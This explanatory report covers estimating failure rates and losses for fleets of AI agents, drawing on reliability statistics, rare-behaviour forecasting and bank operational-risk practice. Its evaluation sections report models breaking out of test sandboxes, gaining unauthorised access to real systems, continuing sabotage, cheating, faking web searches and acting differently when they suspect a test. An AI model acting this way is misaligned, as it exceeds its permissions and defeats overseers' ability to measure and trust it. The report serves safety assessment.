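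Operators can make joint failures smaller in several ways, but not all of them reduce the expected loss. The table uses the earlier example of 100 agents with a shared fault that costs $1 million per agent. The assumptions are that the fault comes from a model update and that two different models would have independent faults.

| Arrangement | Chance of a shared failure per year | Agents that fail | Expected loss from shared faults |
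|---|---|---|---|
| One model, updated everywhere at once | 0.1% | 100 | $100,000 |
| Two models with 50 agents each | 0.2% | 50 | $100,000 |
| One model, with the fault caught after 20 agents | 0.1% | 20 | $20,000 |

Using two models instead of one halves the size of a shared failure but doubles the chance of having one. This greatly helps a company that could survive a loss of $50 million but not $100 million, because it would be ruined only if both models failed in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in a million. A company with only $30 million in reserves would be worse off, because its yearly chance of ruin from shared faults would double. The studies of correlated errors suggest that the faults of two models aren't fully independent in practice. A second model also doesn't protect against a wrong data file or a stolen credential that all the agents use, and if it is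 less reliable than the first, it adds failures of its own.

Mixing models in a fleet may help more against contagion, because an exploit written for one model may not work on another. In Vaid's experiments, an accepted cheat raised cheating to 96% with one model and to 58% with another, so agents on a less susceptible model could slow the spread. An operator still can't rely on variety alone, because persuasion may carry over between models more easily than technical exploits do. Nagaraj and Lee suspect this because a plausible request isn't written for any particular model.

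Segmentation means dividing the fleet into groups that cannot affect one another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, ten equal groups limit an outbreak that starts in one place to a tenth of the size it would otherwise reach. The limit fails if an attacker starts outbreaks in several groups at once, or if the groups have separate credentials but agents in different groups can still message each other or write to a shared file. Even complete separation between agents does not protect against a fault in the model that all the groups run on.

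Staggered updates lower both the size of a shared failure and the expected loss if somebody notices the fault before the update reaches every agent. If an update reaches ten agents a day and the fault appears within two days, about 20 agents are exposed. If the fault appears only at the end of the month, when the agents prepare invoices, the update will have reached all 100. Staggering also can't help with a weakness present in the model from the start, or with a change that the model's developer makes for every customer at once. An operator can avoid such changes by staying on one model version, if the developer allows it, but then waits longer for corrections.

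## Estimating the rate of failures that testing has not shown

Models of severe losses and shared faults need a rate for each kind of failure, but operators have often never seen the failures that matter most. Their only direct evidence may be that an agent has taken many actions, in use or in tests, without a catastrophe. This record puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but for very rare failures the limit is too loose to help much. Analysts can learn more from how close an agent came to failing, or from tests that concentrate on dangerous situations, but they then have to work out what the test results imply for real use.

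### What a clean record proves

Suppose each action independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that n actions in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the rate at which such a record would be only 5% likely, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

After n trials with no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a higher rate would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate could be far lower, so the bound is not an estimate of it. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

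In the running case, one action in a billion causes the $50 million loss. To support a rate that low, the fleet would need 3 billion clean actions, which would take 300 years. After ten clean years, or 100 million actions, the upper bound is three in 100 million. At that rate, the fleet would cause 0.3 catastrophes a year, and the expected annual loss would be $15 million, 30 times the true figure. Ten clean years also can't rule out a fleet with ten times the true rate, because such a fleet would have a 37% chance of the same record.

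Simulated tests could run faster than the fleet, but 3 billion actions would take 75 million sessions of 40 actions each, which would cost $7.5 million even at ten cents a session. The trials also have to be independent. If a catastrophe happens only when a shared fault is present, a year of 10 million actions may be closer to one trial than to 10 million.

The rule also assumes that every failure is detected. If a monitor detects only a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3 / (d × n), so a monitor that misses half of them doubles the bound. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for models cheating on its tests. AISI treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

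### What prior evidence can add

Engineers met this problem in aircraft software long before AI agents. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software meets such a requirement. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no useful prior belief, they derived

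P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t),

where t₀ is the number of clean hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. To reach even odds of surviving a billion hours, the observer would need to see a billion clean hours, which is about 114,000 years.

The same formula works for actions. In the running example, after ten years without a catastrophe, it gives a 9% chance of one in the eleventh year. The true chance is 1%, but the ten-year record would not justify that estimate.

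An observer with a strong prior belief can reach a stronger conclusion, but the testing then contributes very little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude, after a test of only 1,000 hours, that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. The observer must already put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

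Such a belief needs its own support, which can come from the developer's record with similar products. If all n earlier products met the requirement, and the observer began with no opinion about the developer, the chance that the next one will also meet it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product falls short. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

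Finding and fixing faults still leaves the rare ones, because the frequent ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so evaluators have to rebuild their confidence in the repaired system.

They concluded that nobody could validate such low rates for complex software, and that designers should avoid depending on them. British nuclear guidelines took this approach. The guidelines never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it had to act, so any further protection had to come from separate mechanisms. Similarly, an operator who can't show that an agent destroys backups less than once in a billion actions can keep the backups where no agent has the credentials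 to access them.

### Forecasting from how close a model came

A test that records only pass or fail does not show how likely the model was to fail. A model that refuses a harmful request may have had a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-trillion chance of complying, and the test records a pass in both cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that testing has not shown.

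They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sampling many responses, or calculate the probability of a specific output directly from the model. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
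3. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also justifies Pareto tails for large losses. For many distributions, the highest values follow a Gumbel distribution, so Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method.

The line implies that if the most dangerous query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table. Between those rows, k falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the other rows apply the same factor.

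| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the tester had taken one response to each of the 1,000 queries, the test would almost certainly have shown no failures at all.

The forecast can also give the chance of at least one bad response in the whole deployment, using the at-least-one rule with a separate probability for each query. That chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a bad response.

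Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic made them. They used queries for dangerous information that a model should refuse to give. The method used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. They compared it with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

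| Result | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous query: mean error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Most dangerous query: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| At least one bad response, from 1,000 test queries: mean error, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better, especially because an estimate that is too low gives false reassurance. But an error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

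Another test of the method used multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, with many different system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). The forecast probabilities for the worst prompt were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. This test only had models choose answers, which is very different from acting through tools.

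In all these experiments, test and deployment queries came from the same source, and no deployment was more than 1,000 times the size of its test. Forecasting a year of the running case from 1,000 test actions would mean extrapolating by a factor of 10,000.

### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the same forecast on real users' prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The unwanted behaviour was a response that began with an offensive word. The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was too low for all eleven models.

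They trace such errors partly to the shape of the tail. If the highest scores curve away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. A missing kind of input is a more serious problem, because it always makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the inputs. At that rate, a test of 44 inputs has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary inputs. Likewise, if none of an operator's test tasks gives the agent permission to delete infrastructure, the scores contain no information about deletions, and extrapolating from them can't supply it.

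Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They tested for this in a harder version of the game and found no leaks in 8,064 sampled replies, compared with 388 before training. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have.

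*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also from 2026, reports success with a similar forecast, but under easier conditions. It used 309 harmful queries with 25 paraphrases each and split them at random, 30% for the test and 70% for the deployment. Nearly every deployment query therefore had a paraphrase in the test, so no kind of input was missing.

### Importance sampling

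A tester can also make rare failures common enough to measure. In importance sampling, the tester runs dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real use, then corrects for the difference. If a situation makes up a share s of real actions and a share t of tests, each failure in it counts as s / t of a failure.

Suppose that in the running case only one action in 100,000 deletes infrastructure, and one deletion in 10,000 destroys a client's records and backups. Together these give the rate of one in a billion. The tester runs 200,000 tests, half of them deletions, and sees ten catastrophes. Each counts as 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002 of a failure, so the estimated rate is

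10 × 0.00002 / 200,000 = 10⁻⁹.

With ten failures, the standard error is about a third of the estimate. Plain testing would need 10 billion actions to do as well.

However, this precision applies only to deletions. The other 100,000 tests covered ordinary actions and produced no catastrophe, so by the rule of three their failure rate could be as high as three in 100,000, which is 30,000 times the estimate. The tester can ignore this possibility only with good reason to believe that ordinary actions cannot cause the loss, for example because the agent lacks the necessary permissions. Restricting permissions therefore makes an agent easier to test as well as safer. The estimate is also proportional to the assumed share of deletions among real actions, so if deletions are ten times as common as the tester thought, catastrophes from deletions will be ten times as common too.

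Researchers have automated the search for dangerous inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation from the scores that small models assign to possible outputs. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat random sampling. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the search often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so the estimate is zero. An assessor could easily mistake that zero for a sign of excellent safety. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

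### Near misses

A near miss is an event that goes part of the way to a catastrophe. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so an analyst can split one tiny probability into several larger ones and estimate each separately:

P(catastrophe) = P(deletion) × P(wrong target, given a deletion) × P(backups lost, given a wrong target).

In the running case, the three probabilities might be one in 100,000, one in 100 and one in 100, which multiply to one in a billion. The fleet would make about 100 deletions a year, and one of them would hit the wrong target. Ten years of logs would contain about ten near misses but probably no catastrophe. The operator could estimate the last probability by trying to restore backups several hundred times.

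The method fails if the analyst measures a later step under conditions unlike those that follow the earlier steps. The operator might find that one in 100 backup restorations fails on an ordinary day. But an agent that has just deleted the wrong database may have deleted its backups with the same command. If that happens in half of such deletions, the true rate of catastrophes is 50 times the estimate. The chain also leaves out catastrophes that happen through other steps, such as a thief using a stolen credential to wipe everything at once.

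*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an automatic test. The program tries a set of random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates variations with results at least as severe, and repeats until enough responses pass a chosen threshold. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, and after four rounds 30 of 100 prompts pass the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or three in 100,000. The program needed as few as 200 tests to estimate how often a model produces extremely long responses.

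The method works well for length because responses vary in length by small amounts, which gives the program a direction to follow. A deletion either happens or doesn't, so a tester would first have to define intermediate stages. Eshra and colleagues also took their prompts from an artificial distribution, which they built from another model's vocabulary. They therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

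### Replaying real use

OpenAI has tried to make tests match deployment more closely. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They used the share of responses showing each kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after the new model's release. The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

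Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate that OpenAI later measured. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a fault in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the live product, which engineers may be able to remove.

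Overall, the method did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and those are the changes an assessor most needs to foresee. The method is still limited by sample size, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

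Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and systems that change. Letting an untested model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used the company's coding agent. They gave the model the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past responses, among other things. When another model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

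A convincing imitation can show what an agent would try to do, but not what would result. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents at Nubank, a digital bank, in which the bank's engineers replaced every tool that changes something with an imitation. The tests therefore did not cover side effects or stored data. In the running case, such a test could estimate how often the agent issues a wrong delete command, but not how often the backups survive it.

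### Why a 3.1% test rate can't be multiplied by volume

Many published failure rates come from tests that developers made difficult on purpose. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios.

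If the fleet in the running case used this model, its 10 million actions a year would make 250,000 sessions. Multiplying by 3.1% gives 7,750 incidents a year. That would be right only if every session resembled a test scenario, with a weak sandbox and something useful just outside it. The number of incidents from such sessions is

sessions × share that resemble the tests × rate in those sessions.

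| Share of sessions that resemble the tests | Incidents a year |
|---|---|
| All | 7,750 |
| 1 in 100 | 78 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 |
| 1 in a million | 0.008 |

The test provides the 3.1%, but the operator has to estimate the share from its own logs. Other sessions may also produce incidents. Using a file without permission does not always cause a loss, so the analyst still needs the chance that harm follows and its cost. The rate is more useful for comparing models on the same test. The earlier Mythos 5 used files without permission in 39% of scenarios.

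A small change in the scenario can greatly change the failure rate. In tests by AISI, no model began to sabotage research without prompting. But when the testers placed Claude Mythos Preview in the middle of a sabotage attempt, it actively continued 7% of the time. To use the 7% in a risk estimate, an analyst would have to multiply it by the chance that an attempt begins, and the tests give only an upper bound on that chance.

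Rates from real use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios, but they are measured in different units. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model responses) that it monitored. The sandbox test counted different behaviour, and counted it per scenario rather than per completion, so comparing the two rates does not show that real use is 310 times safer. A rate just under 0.01% would still allow almost 1,000 such actions in 10 million completions.

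An estimated failure rate can depend heavily on which transcripts are counted in the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth case and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which gives one in 120 million. All four cases happened in cybersecurity tests that one partner had built and that were connected to the internet by mistake. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary customers, who don't run those tests.

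### New models and adaptive attackers

A test rate applies to the model version tested. If an operator replaces the model every four months, the fleet in the running case completes only about 3.3 million actions with each version. Observing no catastrophes with one version then gives an upper bound of nine catastrophes a year, even if the fleet has run for a decade without a catastrophe.

The operator can carry over some confidence if the new version resembles the old one, but the resemblance may not extend to every risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model handled requests about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists, as one limit of its assessment, that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly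 with scale.

Attackers break the assumption that test and deployment inputs come from the same source. Suppose one in 10,000 versions of a malicious message gets past an agent's defences. If versions arrived at random, the agent would fail on average once in 10,000 attempts. An attacker who tries 10,000 versions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then send a working version to every agent in the fleet. For attacks, an analyst should estimate how much effort it takes to find a working method and how long the operator would take to block it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and leave the effect on their forecasts to later research.

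### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify sessions as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the sessions from each type of conventional test, and 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that the model thinks about being tested while working, but in tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends), the model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. In the replayed conversations, every measure of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use.

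Realistic tests for agents are possible but may not stay realistic for long. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) described simulated sessions that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

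If suspecting a test made a model behave perfectly, only the remaining 4% of runs would be informative. 100,000 runs without a failure would then count as 4,000, and the upper bound from the rule of three would rise from 3 to 75 failures per 100,000 runs. This assumption is extreme, because a model can suspect a test and still act the same way.

The effect of evaluation awareness on models' behaviour is largely unknown. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

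A model's suspicion that it is being tested could even make the measured failure rate too high. In the four cases of unauthorised access, Anthropic's partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes this may attack a system it would leave alone if it knew the system was real. An analyst therefore can't correct for test awareness just by raising the measured rate. Running the same scenarios with stronger and weaker signs of a test would at least show whether suspicion raises or lowers the rate.

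## Checking the estimate and using it in a decision

Some of the worst failures appear neither in an operator's logs nor in its tests. Banks had the same gap in their loss records and filled it with scenarios, in which an analyst describes a possible loss and estimates how often it would happen and how large it would be. Scenarios can cover losses that have never happened, but the resulting risk estimate depends on the judgement of whoever wrote them. Before using such an estimate to approve a fleet of agents, an operator should find out which of those judgements would change the decision if they were different.

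### Scenarios

In the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise, 65 banks supplied 9,687 scenarios, with a median of 115 per bank. Many banks had about twenty times as many scenarios above €10 million as recorded losses of that size. Each scenario has its own expected frequency, so these banks weren't predicting that such losses would become twenty times as common. For example, twenty scenarios each expected once in 100 years together imply one loss every five years. At banks with their own capital models, scenarios and loss records implied broadly similar frequencies of large losses.

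The typical bank's scenarios put a loss above €88 million at once in 100 years and a loss above €194 million at once in 1,000 years. If severities between those points follow a Pareto curve, the tail index is

ln 10 / ln(194 / 88) = 2.9.

An index of 2.9 means a much lighter tail than the index of 1 to 2 that researchers have found in individual banks' recorded losses. With an index of 1.5, the once-in-1,000-years loss would be about €410 million. The two figures used to calculate the 2.9 are medians and may come from different banks, so it is only a rough value. But an analyst can run the same check on any set of scenarios, and a high index may mean that the people who wrote the scenarios didn't imagine losses much larger than the ones they already knew about.

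*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a scenario for AI agents should define the event, estimate the largest probable loss and the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years, and explain how the damage spreads. The stolen credential in the earlier list of shared faults nearly meets this standard, because its entry gives the yearly probability, the number of agents affected and the cost per agent. Some of the shared causes listed in the paper would never show up in a technical test, such as a single court ruling that could make many companies liable for their agents' mistakes at once.

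The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents. The AIUC report also describes an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage, which could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this is a scenario, not a forecast, and that some in the industry point to AIUC's commercial interest in selling such cover. Trout and colleagues don't give the event a probability, so nobody can put it into a loss distribution yet. At one in 100 a year, the direct damage would add $1 billion to the yearly expected loss, but at one in 10,000 it would add only $10 million.

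An operator can use a scenario to ask what would happen if its insurer dropped AI cover in the same week that its model provider withdrew a model. Trout and colleagues compare the disaster in this scenario with the September 11 attacks, which cost about $150 billion in today's money, including only $56 billion for loss of life and property. A scenario that covers only direct damage can therefore leave out most of the cost.

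### Reverse stress testing

In a reverse stress test, analysts start with ruin and look for what could cause it, whereas in an ordinary stress test they start with an event and estimate the loss. Nagaraj and Lee consider the reverse test especially important for agents, because analysts usually can't list the dangerous events in advance.

Suppose the company in the running case has $10 million in reserves. The table works back from a loss of that size.

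| Route to a $10 million loss | What would have to happen | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 20,000 wrong refunds of $500 in a year, 20 times the usual number | A yearly budget for refunds |
| Faulty update | One action in ten becomes a wrong $500 refund for just over a week | A daily refund limit for the whole fleet |
| Stolen credential | A thief does $1 million of damage through each of ten agents | Separate credentials |
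| Destroyed records | One $50 million loss | Backups that no agent can delete |

The running case assumed that errors are independent, so it leaves out the faulty update. Each refund would look normal, so a monitor that scores single actions might not flag them. With a fleet-wide limit of $200,000 a day, the same refunds would take 50 days instead of a week, which would give staff time to notice.

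The company can also work back from a tolerable probability. If it accepts one catastrophe in 1,000 years and its agents take 10 million actions a year, at most one action in 10 billion can cause a catastrophe. By the rule of three, it would need 30 billion actions without a catastrophe to support that rate, which would take 3,000 years. It can't show that the agents are safe enough, so it has to remove the route to the loss. Reverse stress tests don't provide probabilities, though, and they miss any route that nobody thinks of.

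### Changing the assumptions

The estimate for the earlier fleet with 1,000 small errors a year rested on three judgements: a severe failure happens once in 20 years, costs at least $1 million and has a tail index of 1.5. Changing only the index gives these results:

| Tail index | Expected annual loss | Value at risk, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.6 million | $7.6 million |
| 1.5 | $0.65 million | $14.1 million |
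| 1.2 | $0.8 million | $27 million |
| 1 | Infinite | $50.5 million |

An analyst who reports only the $14.1 million is hiding most of what the reader needs to know.

The same applies to the share of risk that comes from common causes. For the 100 agents that each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million failure, each percentage point of shared risk adds roughly $1 million to expected shortfall at 99%. The shortfall is $5.3 million if 1% of each agent's risk is shared, $13.9 million if 10% is, and about $23 million if 20% is.

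A third check is to add one large loss to the data and refit the model. The usual estimate of a Pareto index from n losses above $1,000 is

a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / $1,000).

If a company has 100 losses in a year and the formula gives an index of 1.5, the sum of logarithms is 66.7. One more loss, of $10 million, adds 9.2 to the sum and lowers the index to 1.33. The single-loss approximation at 99.9% then rises from $2.2 million to $5.7 million. A loss that large would occur on average once in 10,000 years under the first model, and still only about once in 2,100 years under the refitted one, so the analyst should suspect that it came from a different mechanism and model it separately.

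### Comparing the estimate with other evidence

An organisation can check its estimate of how often events occur against other organisations' losses. In the 2008 exercise, the typical bank had 0.82 losses of at least €20,000 a year for each billion euros of assets, so a bank with €50 billion would expect about 41. A bank that recorded five might be unusually careful, or it might be failing to record some losses. The Basel Committee found that the frequency of losses varied greatly between regions but their sizes were more consistent. This suggests taking frequencies from an organisation's own records and sizes from those of other organisations.

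Agent operators can't yet make this comparison properly. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of incidents and near misses, because public collections are biased and lack detail. They also warn that agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results, so a low incident count may only reflect poor detection.

Comparing the estimate with later outcomes, known as back-testing, works badly at the 99.9% level. Five years in a row below the threshold are 99.5% likely if the model is right and still 95% likely if the true chance of exceeding the threshold is ten times higher, so such a record hardly distinguishes a sound model from a dangerous one. By the rule of three, supporting the estimate would again take about 3,000 years without exceeding the threshold. A single year above the threshold is much more informative, because the chance of seeing one within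 five years is only 0.5% if the model is right.

An analyst can test the model's less extreme predictions. If the model is accurate, losses should exceed its monthly 90% level in about 3.6 of 36 months, and the probability of nine or more such months is below 1%. Passing this test shows only that the model predicts ordinary losses. For extreme levels, Opdyke reports that the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is often several times the estimate.

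### What became of banks' own models

The official name for banks' own models was the advanced measurement approach. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing it. The models were complex, and banks built them so differently that nobody could compare the results, which had weakened confidence in reported capital ratios.

The 2008 exercise had already given reason for concern. The typical bank with its own model held operational risk capital equal to 10.8% of its gross income, while the simplest official formula required 15%. For each loss above €100,000 in a year, banks with their own models held €16.9 million in capital and the others held €28.9 million. The Basel Committee noted that banks with models tended to be larger and better at recording losses, which may explain part of the gap. But these banks also had a financial interest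 in low figures, and outcomes could not prove the figures wrong.

The final rules, agreed in 2017, replaced the models and the simpler formulas with one standard calculation. It starts with a charge based on the size of the bank's business and multiplies it by

ln(e − 1 + (15 × average annual losses / size charge)^0.8).

A bank with a size charge of €270 million and average losses of €18 million a year has a multiplier of 1. If its losses double, its required capital rises 24% to €335 million. Supervisors may also fix the multiplier at 1, so that past losses have no effect. The formula is easy to check, but it couldn't distinguish the running case from a fleet with no catastrophe risk until the catastrophe had happened.

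Banks and modellers objected to the new approach. *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), a reply from the industry associations IIF and GFMA, supported the general aim but warned of a very significant effect on total capital. Opdyke called the approach less sensitive to risk and wrote that specialists had criticised it strongly and universally. According to *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA*, banks still have good reasons to invest in models after the European Union changed its rules in January 2025. Supervisors can also demand extra capital from individual banks, and risk managers expected more attention to shift to those demands.

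The standard formula also raises disputes. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Committee had to clarify in March 2026 how rental income from investment properties counts towards the size of a bank's business. That question is much narrower than the shape of a loss tail, which helps a regulator that has to treat thousands of banks alike. An operator deciding whether to give its own agents a new permission has less need for comparability and more need to know which failures could ruin it.

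### Is a loss model better than a scorecard?

The history of bank models suggests that when an analyst guesses the frequency of severe failures and the tail index, the resulting loss estimate may be no more reliable than a rating of 4 out of 5, even though it looks more scientific. This criticism is correct for a model fitted only to a log of small errors, because the model gives the same value at risk for the running case and for an otherwise identical case without catastrophes.

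One can test the objection to a model that includes severe failures by checking whether the recommended decision stays the same across a wide range of guesses. In this table, the optimistic case has one severe failure every 50 years and a tail index of 2, while the pessimistic case has one every 10 years and a tail index of 1.2.

| Result for the fleet | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 99.9% | $5.0 million | $47 million |
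| Reduction from halving small errors | $0.25 million | $0.25 million |
| Reduction from halving severe failures | $1.3 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss saved by halving small errors | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected loss saved by halving severe failures | $20,000 | $300,000 |

The value at risk varies by a factor of nine, so it's a poor basis for setting an exact reserve. But under either set of guesses, halving severe failures reduces it at least five times as much as halving small errors, so a company worried about ruin can choose to target severe failures. If a company cares only about average cost, it needs to know more before choosing, because the two sets of guesses rank the controls in opposite order by expected loss.

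A scorecard would have given one ranking without showing that it depended on a guess. The loss model is therefore better for comparing decisions, provided the analyst reports the range. If the analyst reports a single figure to the nearest dollar, the loss model may be worse than a scorecard, because readers are more likely to believe the figure.

### Why a reserve can't offset irreversible harm

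As noted earlier, Nagaraj and Lee object that no later payment can undo a data leak and that different harms have no common unit. They add that safeguards, unlike the dollars in a reserve, aren't interchangeable. For example, hours of human review can't replace backups, and backups can't recall leaked data.

They also prove that some controls can't meet a limit on extreme harm at any price. Suppose a catastrophic action causes at least θ of harm and happens in a share p of sessions. If neither review nor repair can affect it, the expected shortfall at level α is at least

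θ × p / (1 − α),

as long as p is no more than 1 − α. With θ = $50,000, p = 0.59% and α = 99%, the minimum is $29,500 per session. In their simulation, the figure was about $148,000 because most catastrophes cost much more than $50,000. The limit in the example was $2,500, and meeting it required making about 99% of the catastrophic actions impossible.

The proof assumes that review can't stop the catastrophic action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if reviewers block a share q of such actions, the minimum falls in proportion to 1 − q. In the simulated example, reviewers would have to block more than 98% of these actions to meet the limit. That may be possible when a person must approve every deletion, but Grigorev approved the command that destroyed the DataTalks.Club database. The parameters are illustrative, so the 98% figure isn't a standard for real reviewers.

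Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, treat irreversible actions as a risk that companies can price and insure. In their view, an agent that takes such actions can be acceptable if its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A reserve of $50 million can let a company survive the compensation it owes for destroying a client's records, but it can't restore the records. Pricing makes sense when the people harmed would accept money for the harm, but it's hard to defend when the harm falls on patients or others who never agreed to the risk.

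### Hard limits on permissions and transaction size

A hard limit prevents the agent from taking an action instead of making the action less likely. Nagaraj and Lee describe two ways to do this: withholding a permission, or sending irreversible actions through a separate, non-agent process with its own authorisation. The payment system or database must enforce the limit. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a hard limit, because a confused or compromised agent can ignore it.

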